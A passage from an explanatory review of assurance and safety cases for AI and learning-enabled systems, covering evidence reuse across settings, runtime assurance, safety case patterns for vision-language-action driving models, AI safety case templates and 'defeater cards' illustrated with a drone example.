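The developers may later want to add a fourth airport. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much old experience counts in a new setting. In its example for road vehicles, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting justify 84.4 per cent confidence, and adding 1,000 from the old setting raises this to 89.9 per cent. Further old evidence adds less and less confidence, because the assumptions that connect the two settings limit how much it can contribute. For the taxiing system, one such assumption would be that the new airport has no unfamiliar obstacles, which is again a claim about labels.

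Some of the assurance case can also be evaluated while the system is operating. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculate the probability that a system with learned parts has a given safety property, and use the result to guide decisions about risk during operation. They demonstrated this on a real autonomous aviation system. Such a calculation can detect when a stated property has become less likely to hold, but it cannot identify a property that nobody has stated.

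### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Alves and colleagues concede that assurance cases "cannot yet guarantee effectiveness". Conventional certification has a stronger safety record, although there is a better explanation of why assurance cases should work. Industries that use assurance cases differ from those that don't in many other ways, so comparing their accident rates would reveal little about whether the cases work. Researchers could run a more practical experiment by planting known gaps in some arguments and counting how many of them reviewers find with and without an explicit case.

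Recent work on AI has mostly produced new kinds of assurance case and has not run tests like this. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while somebody is behind it. The paper's method, RAISE, extends a standard hazard analysis to list safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, and provides one argument pattern for rejecting an instruction and another for accepting it.

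Yu and colleagues built an assurance case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, covering nine situations such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. The case shows that engineers can fill in the patterns, but not that a car would be safer or that independent reviewers would find more faults. Yu and colleagues also find that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on the context, and that each instruction needs an explicit label. The requirement "reject dangerous instructions" therefore has the same weakness as "avoid obstacles", because the argument is only as complete as someone's list of what is dangerous.

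In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases for AI systems in general, and provide reusable templates. They explain that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update the model after the owner has finished the safety case. Sometimes there is no correct answer to test against, and the best available claim is that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. That can be a fair standard, but the old system may never have been shown to be safe. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where mistakes are unlikely to cause deaths.

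Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) address the search for defeaters in *Defeater Cards*. They surveyed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly, including who found it, what assumptions it depends on, how serious it is and what risk remains after the remedy. Several defeaters they found in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Their card requires the author to be specific. The team filled in cards for a small drone and for a molecular program, which carries out its logic with DNA, and published 12 more from seven safety-critical systems.

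The drone card shows both the value and the limits of the form. The original argument was based on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, poorly calibrated sensors can make the same error together, in which case combining them makes detection less reliable. That is a much better objection than "the sensors might fail". But the card also lists evasive manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit, without giving the total time. Its main remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun, which would not correct a badly calibrated radar. Completing every field did not prevent these two problems, but a reviewer could spot them because the card sets them out.

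Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies to test whether the cards help other people find or resolve defeaters. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its records with minor doubts and omits the serious ones. A public collection of cards from earlier systems makes this harder, because a reviewer can ask why a doubt recorded for a similar system is missing from the new case.
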